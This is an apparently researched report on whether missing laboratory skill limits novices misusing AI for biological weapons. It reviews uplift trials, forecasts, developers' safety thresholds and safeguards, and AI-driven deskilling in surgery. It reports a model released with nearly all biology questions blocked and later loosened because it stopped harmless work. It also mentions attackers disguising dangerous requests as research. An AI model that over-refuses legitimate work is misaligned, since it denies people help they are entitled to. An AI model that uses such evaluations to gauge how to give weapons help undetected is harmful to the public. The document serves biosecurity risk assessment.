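Brent and McKelvey, of RAND, discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make an explosive, which he used in an attack. He had no career in chemistry, although complex chemical work is supposed to need tacit skill. From this case and past efforts to document work with viruses, they draw a list of elements that help a technical project succeed, and they argue that a language model can describe all of them. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a virological test case, judged the guidance accurate,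 and concluded that models could already guide motivated people.

The case shows that someone can do demanding and dangerous technical work without an apprenticeship. It is much weaker evidence that tacit skill was unnecessary. The attacker may have picked up the skill by practising, as the laser builders did, and a list of what led to his success might not include it. Such lists are also easier to write afterwards, once people know what mattered.

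This self-taught attacker is also a single case, and researchers noticed him because he succeeded. His case would look the same if only one in a hundred such attackers got that far. Estimating the chances of success would require counting the people who tried and failed, and most of them leave no record.

The step from chemistry to biology is uncertain too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book argues that living things are especially difficult to work with because they change and react to handling, whereas the materials in other weapons behave more predictably. Aum Shinrikyo allows a rough comparison because it tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. It carried out a lethal chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its biological programme produced nothing that worked. Both programmes had the same leader and the same need for secrecy, so general mismanagement can't fully explain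 the difference. But they may have differed in staff and luck, and a single group is limited evidence.

If a chemical case is weak evidence about biology, then so are MacKenzie and Spinardi's nuclear cases, which writers on biological weapons often cite.

Accurate guidance from a model does not show that anyone could carry it out in the lab. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that being able to carry it out is the test that matters.

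### Quick skills and slow judgement

In an October 2026 article, Jia and colleagues at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to arrange laboratory skills by how long people take to learn them. They say basic hand techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, while running a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months. Learning to work out why something has failed in a way that nobody has documented takes years, they say. They agree that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier for novices, but don't agree that the whole range is.

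Jia and colleagues also cite iGEM and amateur laboratories, but as evidence that basic skills are easy to acquire. About 7,500 students take part in the iGEM contest every year, and American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

The two sides agree surprisingly closely about the facts. The experienced amateurs in Manchester took weeks to learn to measure liquids, and SecureBio's scientists say that basic techniques take weeks to learn without supervision. Jefferson and colleagues call this a notable challenge for amateurs, while Jia and colleagues call it relatively easy. It is a challenge for a hobbyist with one free evening a week, but a small part of the work for somebody prepared to spend a year on a plan.

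The numbers on students and degrees show that laboratory skill is common, which matters because arguments about unskilled novices don't apply to people who already have it. The numbers don't show how quickly a person working alone and in secret would learn, because the iGEM teams had academics to guide them and people with degrees had years of teaching.

The main disagreement is over which skills a harmful outcome would require. If it required only skills that people can learn quickly, inexperience would be little protection, and past programmes would have failed mostly because of how ambitious they were. If it also required skills that take a long time to learn, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would still hold with some adjustment. Jia and colleagues think the quickly learned skills are enough for at least some kinds of misuse. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a full defence would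 need details that responsible people don't share.

### What the writers want

The idea of tacit knowledge has had political uses from the start. Dennis recounts that Polanyi developed it partly to argue against state planning of science, since a government could not direct what only working scientists knew. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped for nuclear disarmament, which would be more attractive if it could last. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention and warns against regulating new technology as a first response. Jefferson and her colleagues belonged to a synthetic biology research centre and worked with its scientists. SecureBio and the RAND researchers want better tests and stronger safeguards, which matter more if skill is a weak barrier.

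None of this makes anybody's argument wrong, and several of these writers concede points that an advocate would want to keep. When Montgomery suggested leaving hostile groups to waste their money on weapons they could not build, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejected the idea because "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". Her answer is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with confidence that the skill barrier will hold.

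### Evidence that could separate the views

Studying more weapons history would help only a little, because there have been so few programmes and their archives are mostly closed. We could learn more from harmless work such as drug manufacturing. Drug companies often move a process from one plant to another, and a study of a few hundred such moves could compare those where the original team visited with those where it only sent documents. If visits made little difference once the documents were thorough, Stepnogorsk would look like an exception. Companies probably send people when they expect trouble, so assigning the visits at random would make the comparison fairer.

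Longer trials with ordinary laboratory tasks would test SecureBio's distinction. If novices mostly lack skills that can be learned quickly, many more of them should succeed after six months than after two. If they lack expert judgement, their results should level off early unless an AI model or an experienced colleague supplies it. Putting some participants in teams would also show whether groups gain the advantage that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects or lose it to the work of coordinating.

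For the historical cases, researchers could first define success, then have people who don't know the outcome attribute each recorded setback to missing know-how, a bad plan, poor supplies or interference from superiors. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar with the notebooks from the Cambridge trial, and it considerably changed the interpretation of the trial. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls for observing scientists who use AI in their experiments to see what they can do with it, where they get stuck and how they get past the problem.

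## How forecasters, developers and governments judge the barrier

Developers and governments have to decide how much to rely on missing skill as a barrier while experts still disagree about it. In August 2025, as the Cambridge trial was ending, its organisers told the Forecasting Research Institute about it, and the institute saw a chance to check some of those experts' expectations against a result.

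### Predicting the Cambridge trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results came in, they asked what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. The median forecast was 12% for novices with the internet alone and 27% for those who also had LLMs. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

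Only the second forecast was clearly wrong. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 15%, so the forecast of 12% may have been reasonable. For the LLM group, the range is about 1% to 13%, well below the forecast of 27%. The trial's researchers had been even more optimistic when they planned it.

Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the biosecurity experts fell in between. The virologists know the work best, yet they thought it easiest for beginners. Like the surgeons who left out half the steps when teaching, they may no longer notice how much they know. But there were only 17 virologists, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it matters beyond forecasting, because developers rely on such experts to judge whether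 a novice's plan would work.

### From the trial to the risk of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a median of 0.18% and disagreed almost as widely.

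The wide disagreement makes sense because the trial tested only one factor in the risk. Someone might overestimate novices and still think an outbreak unlikely because hardly anyone wants to cause one. Another person might expect novices to fail but worry about laboratory accidents or state programmes. A bad forecast of the trial therefore shows that someone misjudged what beginners could do with mid-2025 models, but not that their estimate of the overall risk is too high. The risk estimates are almost impossible to check, because a year without an outbreak is likely whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%.

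Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 people answered again, having seen the trial results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates were also closer together, but some people may have moved towards the group's forecasts rather than responded to the results.

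The researchers then asked people to imagine repeating the trial with 2026 models. If 25% of the LLM group succeeded and still 5% of the internet group did, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%.

Respondents' estimates of the risk rise more slowly than the novices' success rate. They are roughly what we would get if a third of the risk grew in proportion to that rate and the rest did not change, which would give 0.7% and 1.2%. Parry and colleagues did not ask respondents to divide up the risk this way, and nobody has measured the link between novices' success and the risk. But the split fits a definition of outbreaks that includes accidents in professional laboratories, which have little to do with novices.

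Most respondents did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. After seeing the results, they predicted a median success rate for the LLM group of 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since Rodriguez and colleagues later found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that held novices back in the trial.

### How Anthropic treats missing skill

AI developers set thresholds in their safety frameworks and apply stronger safeguards to models that reach them. In work for Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compare these frameworks in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They find that the test in most frameworks is whether a model gives non-experts substantial and reliable help in producing and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

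Anthropic's first threshold, CB-1, concerns known chemical and biological weapons. It is reached when a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Part of the evidence comes from a trial in which people had two days to write a plan, which experts then scored. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives average scores of 25% with only the internet, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with the stronger Claude Opus 4. Everyone who used Opus 4 still made critical errors.

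Opus 4 raised the score about 2.5-fold, short of the 2.8-fold increase Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had only eight to ten people each, and lists such a trial for only one of seven developers. Anthropic gives the Opus 4 score a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points, which alone would put the increase anywhere from about twofold to threefold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

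The risk report gives three reasons why such scores are hard to translate into real risk: Anthropic does not know how skilled an attacker would be, it has to test models on safer substitutes for the dangerous work, and "experts disagree on the importance of tacit knowledge". The report therefore leaves open how much a lack of skill would hold attackers back. It calls the risk "very low but not negligible", and for Anthropic's strongest models it bases this judgement mainly on the company's safeguards rather than on assuming that users would fail at the lab work.

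But a belief about practical difficulty does affect how developers design those safeguards. Anthropic expects a non-expert would need help over weeks or months, so it concentrates on preventing sustained assistance. It acknowledges that this assumption could be wrong and says it would then be less confident in its protections.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 described this risk as "low" rather than "very low". The month before, Anthropic had disclosed a lapse in its protections, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer's risk rating can therefore change without any new evidence about skill.

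### When the model lacks the judgement

A model reaches Anthropic's second threshold, CB-2, if it can do the job of the few specialists whose expertise is currently the main barrier to developing new weapons. The Mythos 5.1 card concludes that the model falls short because it has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and tends to make mistakes that only an expert would catch.

In this case, Anthropic does count missing know-how as a reason for lower risk. But the model lacks the know-how, rather than the user, and developers are working to improve those abilities. That makes this a less durable protection than a user's lack of manual skill would be.

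Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold has also become harder. In June 2026, Anthropic called its conclusion that Mythos 5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic has restricted access to dual-use biology on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it judged that neither had crossed the threshold.

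*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the biology results for the next version, released in November. Teams of scientists had 16 hours to work with the model on research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But they rated no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

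Mowshowitz agrees with this verdict but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot check the decision when a score keeps rising towards an unstated limit. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, calls for more tests with human participants and for independent risk assessments.

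### Reflection, Amazon, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Reflection relies more openly on barriers outside the model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But 17 of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of that group's points.

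Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The trial can't establish this, because it had no internet-only group to compare against. Almost everyone also scored zero, so the test can't distinguish a model that gives no help from one that gives considerable but insufficient help. The result does suggest that complete beginners can't write a good plan in an afternoon.

Reflection acknowledges that the trial did not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill or troubleshooting. Yet it rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", citing its test results, the availability of similar models and "real-world barriers to misuse that lie outside the model". If those barriers include practical skill, the rating relies partly on something Reflection did not measure.

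The barrier also can't justify the term "limited", which means that Beam adds no material risk beyond comparable open models. Someone who lacked laboratory skill would lack it whichever model they used, so the barrier is relevant only to how dangerous all of these models are, not to how Beam compares with the others. Reflection says it has begun early work on laboratory trials for more capable models.

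Gupta and colleagues describe Amazon's approach. They mention that a model might reduce the need for tacit knowledge, but their study scores written plans and so does not measure physical skill. One group of participants used only public tools, a second had an Amazon model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

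The comparison between people who started with and without the model is sound in principle. The results for revised plans are harder to interpret because no group spent a second day revising without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra day.

OpenAI's safety framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices make known biological threats. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI also tests some models on hard-to-find know-how, so it treats tacit knowledge partly as something a model might supply, but it is uncertain what novices could do with that knowledge.

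Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its equivalent threshold, mainly because the model generally did not give sufficiently complete and detailed instructions. This judgement is based on the model's written output, without considering the user's practical skill, so it offers no reassurance about a later model that does give complete instructions.

### Whether to act before the evidence arrives

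The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote with the backing of over 30 countries, also says it remains hard to tell how much practical barriers still hold attackers back. It notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. As Gupta and colleagues mention, the report calls the problem this uncertainty creates the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for proof, it may arrive too late.

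Brent and McKelvey want safety assessments to stop relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. There is a case for acting early even if they are wrong about the history, because a small chance of catastrophe can justify considerable expense. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, each additional tenth of a percentage point of annual risk adds $1 billion a year in expected damage. Another trial like the one in Cambridge would provide better evidence for a tiny fraction of that amount.

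Acting early also has drawbacks, mostly for people with legitimate work. As Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked because it worried that skilled attackers could disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, but kept them for dual-use work.

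Anthropic could correct its decision because it runs the model on its own computers. A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Evidence about novices also goes out of date quickly, as the Cambridge trial's results did. It therefore makes sense to ask for stronger evidence before an open release than before a hosted one, and to be most cautious about relying on a skill barrier that might weaken in a year or two.

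### Novices or trained people

Everyone in the Cambridge trial was a novice, and most developers' thresholds also concern people without much training. But the companies define a novice differently, and a model that is useless to someone with no scientific education could still be useful to someone with a science degree. Reflection's participants had no scientific education. Amazon's participants for the biological scenarios had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers people with undergraduate science degrees.

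One argument for studying novices is that there are many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would try to cause mass harm, whatever their education. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people. The United States awards about 131,500 biology degrees a year, so ten years of graduates would include about one. The graduates would have to be more than 200 times as likely to succeed as the novices to pose the greater danger.

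That margin could be realistic. So few novices completed even the separate tasks in the Cambridge trial that their chance of completing a whole project alone could be tiny. The calculation also assumes that training is unrelated to intent or opportunity, but the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory.

The main argument for studying trained people is that a warning based on novices' success will come late. If trained people are better at judging a model's answers, they will probably benefit from a better model before novices do. Anthropic found some support for this in its Mythos 5.1 tests, where users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

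Another exercise with Mythos 5.1 suggests how much trained people might gain. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone experienced in using LLMs, planned how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams had specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the other three.

The model may therefore have made up for much of what the generalists did not know, but the exercise had no unaided teams for comparison, so it can't show how much. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, though that is only their own estimate. The participants produced only plans, so the exercise provides little evidence about somatic skill.

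Anthropic is cautious about trained users in its other documents as well. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic says the model could give limited help to people who lack the necessary ability, but is unsure how much it might speed up the work of people who already have expertise. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company has blocked scientists whose use "could support biological weapons development". The blocks do not prove that the scientists meant harm, or that Claude gave them much help. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* includes cases of biological misuse, but the only misuse it describes that involved the company's strongest models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities.

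Researchers have a practical reason to prefer novices, who are easier to compare with one another than trained people are. A new graduate and a laboratory head with 20 years' experience are both trained, but they may benefit from AI in different ways. A trial could account for this by giving each person two similar, harmless tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and comparing that person's two results. Such a trial could start with recent graduates, who are more numerous than senior scientists and closer to the people that Anthropic's first threshold describes.

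### Measures that do not depend on missing skill

Some protections would be worth having whichever side is right about tacit knowledge. The best established is DNA order screening, in which companies that make synthetic DNA compare orders with sequences of concern and check that customers have a legitimate purpose. In 2024, the United States published a framework that required recipients of federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders, and a presidential order in May 2025 called for it to be revised. The UK issued voluntary guidance in October 2024.

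Automated laboratories run experiments for customers who may never visit them. Biosecurity specialists have proposed that these laboratories confirm who a customer is and what the work is for, much as DNA suppliers do. These checks are still mostly proposed or voluntary rather than required by law.

Limits on hazardous data have a similar status. They are meant to keep a small amount of especially sensitive biological data out of general circulation and out of training sets for widely available models, while leaving the rest open. Some developers of biological AI models have voluntarily excluded such data from training, and researchers have proposed graded access, with stricter checks for more sensitive material.

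Developers can also check who uses their most capable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 has fewer restrictions, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use it. Anthropic thus treats trained people as both the most likely to benefit and a possible source of risk.

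All these measures apply to skilled and unskilled people alike, so the case for them does not depend on another trial with novices. They matter most if the skill barrier is weak, but even a strong barrier would do little to stop a trained scientist or a state. In a passage that Anthropic quotes, the US intelligence agencies warn in their 2026 threat assessment that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". They also conclude that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes, which can hire the people they need.

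## What happens when these systems are used at work

AI can also cause accidental harm. A surgeon may trust a system that is wrong, or rely on it for so long that she can no longer operate well without it. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals record results and regulators collect accident reports, but factories and laboratories could have the same problems.

### Wrong positions in sinus surgery

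When a model told volunteers at Los Alamos to press a red button, anyone looking at the machine could see that it didn't have one. Surgeons can't always check a system's output so easily. In sinus operations they work close to the brain and to arteries they can't see. Some use the TruDi Navigation System, which shows them where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, which sold the system, announced that TruDi would use machine learning to identify anatomy and calculate a path between two points the surgeon chooses.

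A Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted the incident reports about TruDi sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the three years or so before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

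Reports therefore rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. The association with the AI is striking, but it doesn't show that the AI caused any of the injuries. Reuters doesn't say how many operations used TruDi in each period, and if surgeons used it nine times as often, the number of reports per operation may not have changed. The FDA also warns that reports often lack detail, that several can describe the same incident, and that they can't establish blame on their own.

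Both stroke patients are suing. One lawsuit claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology, a claim Reuters could not verify. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device. Comparing injury rates per operation with the old and new software would be much more informative.

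### Recalls, and trials in which AI helped

The wider figures have similar limits. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI, but only about 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. In a separate set of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, which *From model failure to system harm* cites, 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. These are percentages of reports, so they don't measure how likely a device is to hurt someone.

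Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a company or regulator has decided that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices and found that 60 of them accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. According to MedTech Dive, the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

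Most AI devices reach the American market without a trial on patients, so most recalled devices would lack one even if trials made no difference. But the study also found that devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, which their large number doesn't explain. One possible reason is that companies that skip trials are also less careful in other ways.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from randomised trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several of them. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and had 44% less reading to do. No more cancers appeared between screenings with AI support than under the usual system. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients when using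 AI and 40.4% when not.

These are detection tasks, in which the AI marks a spot and the doctor can look again. AI has helped less with open-ended diagnosis. In the one randomised trial Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. In other experiments in the review, incorrect suggestions misled clinicians, including doctors trained in how AI works.

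The benefit of AI guidance may therefore depend on whether its user can check it. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, July 2026) describes a system that lays an AI-generated model of a patient's joint over live video of the operation. A surgeon can compare the model with the tissue the camera shows, but she has less to compare when an instrument is behind bone.

### Nineteen doctors in Poland

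To check a system's work, users must also have kept the skill themselves. Colonoscopy is a good setting for studying whether they do, because doctors already measure how well they perform it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a flexible camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

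Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The system marked suspected growths on the screen and ran only on some days, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

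Detection without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Three months seems a short time to lose a skill these doctors had practised for an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. If so, they had lost a habit of attention, which might return faster than a forgotten technique.

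Other things also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The median patient was also three years younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but age was only recorded in that adjustment as under 60 or not.

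Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, below the 28.4% they had achieved before AI was introduced. Either they had become worse at finding adenomas, even with the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer to find. A group of similar doctors who never had AI, followed over the same months, would have helped to separate these explanations.

The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, as Budzyń and colleagues point out about the clinics that started with the highest rates. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

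### Follow-ups in Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial the next year found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

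| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than before they had it, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors did the examinations. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, whereas the estimate for the Polish doctors was 31% lower.

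Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their trial could also have missed a loss. It excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Trainees also improve with practice, which could hide some harm caused by AI.

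*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Japanese hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline. But a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors without AI found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Another possible explanation is that the two groups of patients differed, since the study was not randomised and an invasive cancer is presumably harder to overlook than a tiny polyp.

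On this evidence, using AI for a few months probably does not permanently damage an experienced doctor's visual skill. Nobody has yet studied doctors who have used it every day for ten years, or who trained with it from the start. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths, so the long-term benefit is also uncertain.

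### Trainees with too little to do

A craft can also decline because beginners never learn it. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, spent two years comparing robotic and traditional surgery at five American hospitals. He watched 94 operations totaling 478 hours, according to *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 other hospitals.

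Beane (2018) explains in *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* that in traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs the trainee's hands for most of the work, so the trainee learns by helping. With a robot, the senior surgeon can do nearly everything alone from the console. Trainees stood at the bedside clearing smoke and fluid or sat at a second console waiting for a turn. When they got one, the senior surgeon often took back control. Beane told UC Santa Barbara, where he taught, that trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice".

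A minority of trainees became competent anyway. *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane's full study, attributes this to "norm- and policy-challenging practices". Some trainees specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. Others spent long hours on simulators and watching recorded operations, or operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. The rest struggled. A senior surgeon told Beane that they had only watched, and "watching a movie doesn't make you an actor". They still finished their training with the same legal right to operate with a robot.

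These robots had no learned skills. Trainees got less practice because the robots made their help unnecessary, and a robot that does part of the operation itself would leave them even less to do.

Beane's fieldwork is several years old, but recent measurements from one hospital agree with it. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) used the robot's logs from 59 lung operations in 2022 and 2023. Senior trainees accounted for 15% of the instruments' movement and 23% of the time in active use. Junior trainees did almost nothing. A senior trainee performed at least half the operation, measured by movement, in only two of 42 cases.

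The hospital already had two consoles for every operation, so a second console does not guarantee that trainees get practice. The figures may be low partly because half the senior trainees were visiting from another specialty and because lung surgery is unusually risky. Operations in which trainees took part were not significantly longer or more expensive, but they did involve slightly more bleeding.

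Other studies are more encouraging. *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) compared trainees' estimates with the robot's records and found that trainees did more of the operating than they thought, so complaints about lost practice may be exaggerated. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* reports that trainees in structured programmes can take part in gallbladder removals without more complications. Hospitals can evidently use robots and still train people, provided someone sets aside time for the training.

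### Checking the machine and taking over

Loss of skill matters for safety because hospitals and developers often rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. In the rabbit operations by Yee and colleagues, for example, a surgeon could take control at any moment. To do that well, she had to recognise when something was going wrong and be able to finish the job by hand. If the robot does all the routine work, a surgeon will take over mainly in unusual cases, with less recent practice than surgeons have today.

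Distance from the patient makes this harder. According to an article on intelligent machines from the American Association for Physician Leadership, a surgeon at a console may not know that a robot arm has hit the patient's head unless someone tells her. A camera or force sensor could help her detect the contact, but she would still have to know how to respond.

Keeping everyone's old skills has drawbacks too and isn't always worthwhile. Some deskilling could be acceptable if the AI system is reliable. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 28% of patients before AI, 35% with it, and 22% without it after coming to depend on it. On average, patients would be better off with AI as long as it worked more than about 46% of the time.

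That average is less reassuring if many systems fail at the same time. If a faulty update disabled the system in every hospital, all the doctors would be at 22% on the same day. A missed adenoma may still be found at the next examination, but a surgeon has to control bleeding during the operation. It would therefore make sense to protect emergency skills first, through regular simulator practice and some operations without automation. Hospitals could also measure how doctors perform without AI from time to time, as the Polish and Norwegian researchers did.

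### Testing a skill that comes without reasons

A person supervising a robot can catch its mistakes only as they happen, so someone should also find out when it is likely to fail before it is used with patients. Imitation learning makes this difficult because the demonstrations record what people did but not why, and the trained policy consists of numbers that an assessor can't read as instructions.

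A robot that clips the correct tube in a gallbladder operation may have learned to recognise the tube, or it may have learned to clip whatever lies a certain distance below the gallbladder. Both policies would pass the same test on normal organs, and only a test on an organ with unusual anatomy would distinguish them. The SRT-H team left such organs out of the data it released, so whether its robot learned to recognise the tube remains an open question.

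Developers have made some progress by changing the conditions and seeing how the system responds. The red dye test suggests that SRT-H did not depend on a perfectly clean view, and Yee and colleagues' simulator exposed unsafe policies that prediction scores had not revealed. AI Scientists' Last Exam found that models rarely suggest recalibrating when equipment drifts.

If the robot moves the wrong way, an assessor can also read SRT-H's English instructions to see whether the plan or the movement was at fault. But "move the right arm to the right" does not show what in the image prompted that instruction.

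Tests of behaviour need to be very large to show that failures are rare. If a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error in each operation, it has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 operations without one. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 operations in a row without a serious error. SRT-H's main test used eight organs. Simulators can run enough trials, but their results are less reliable for living tissue.

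Results from one place or software version may not hold for the next. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. They found that it separated patients who would develop sepsis from the rest only slightly better than chance (0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices had received new versions after approval.

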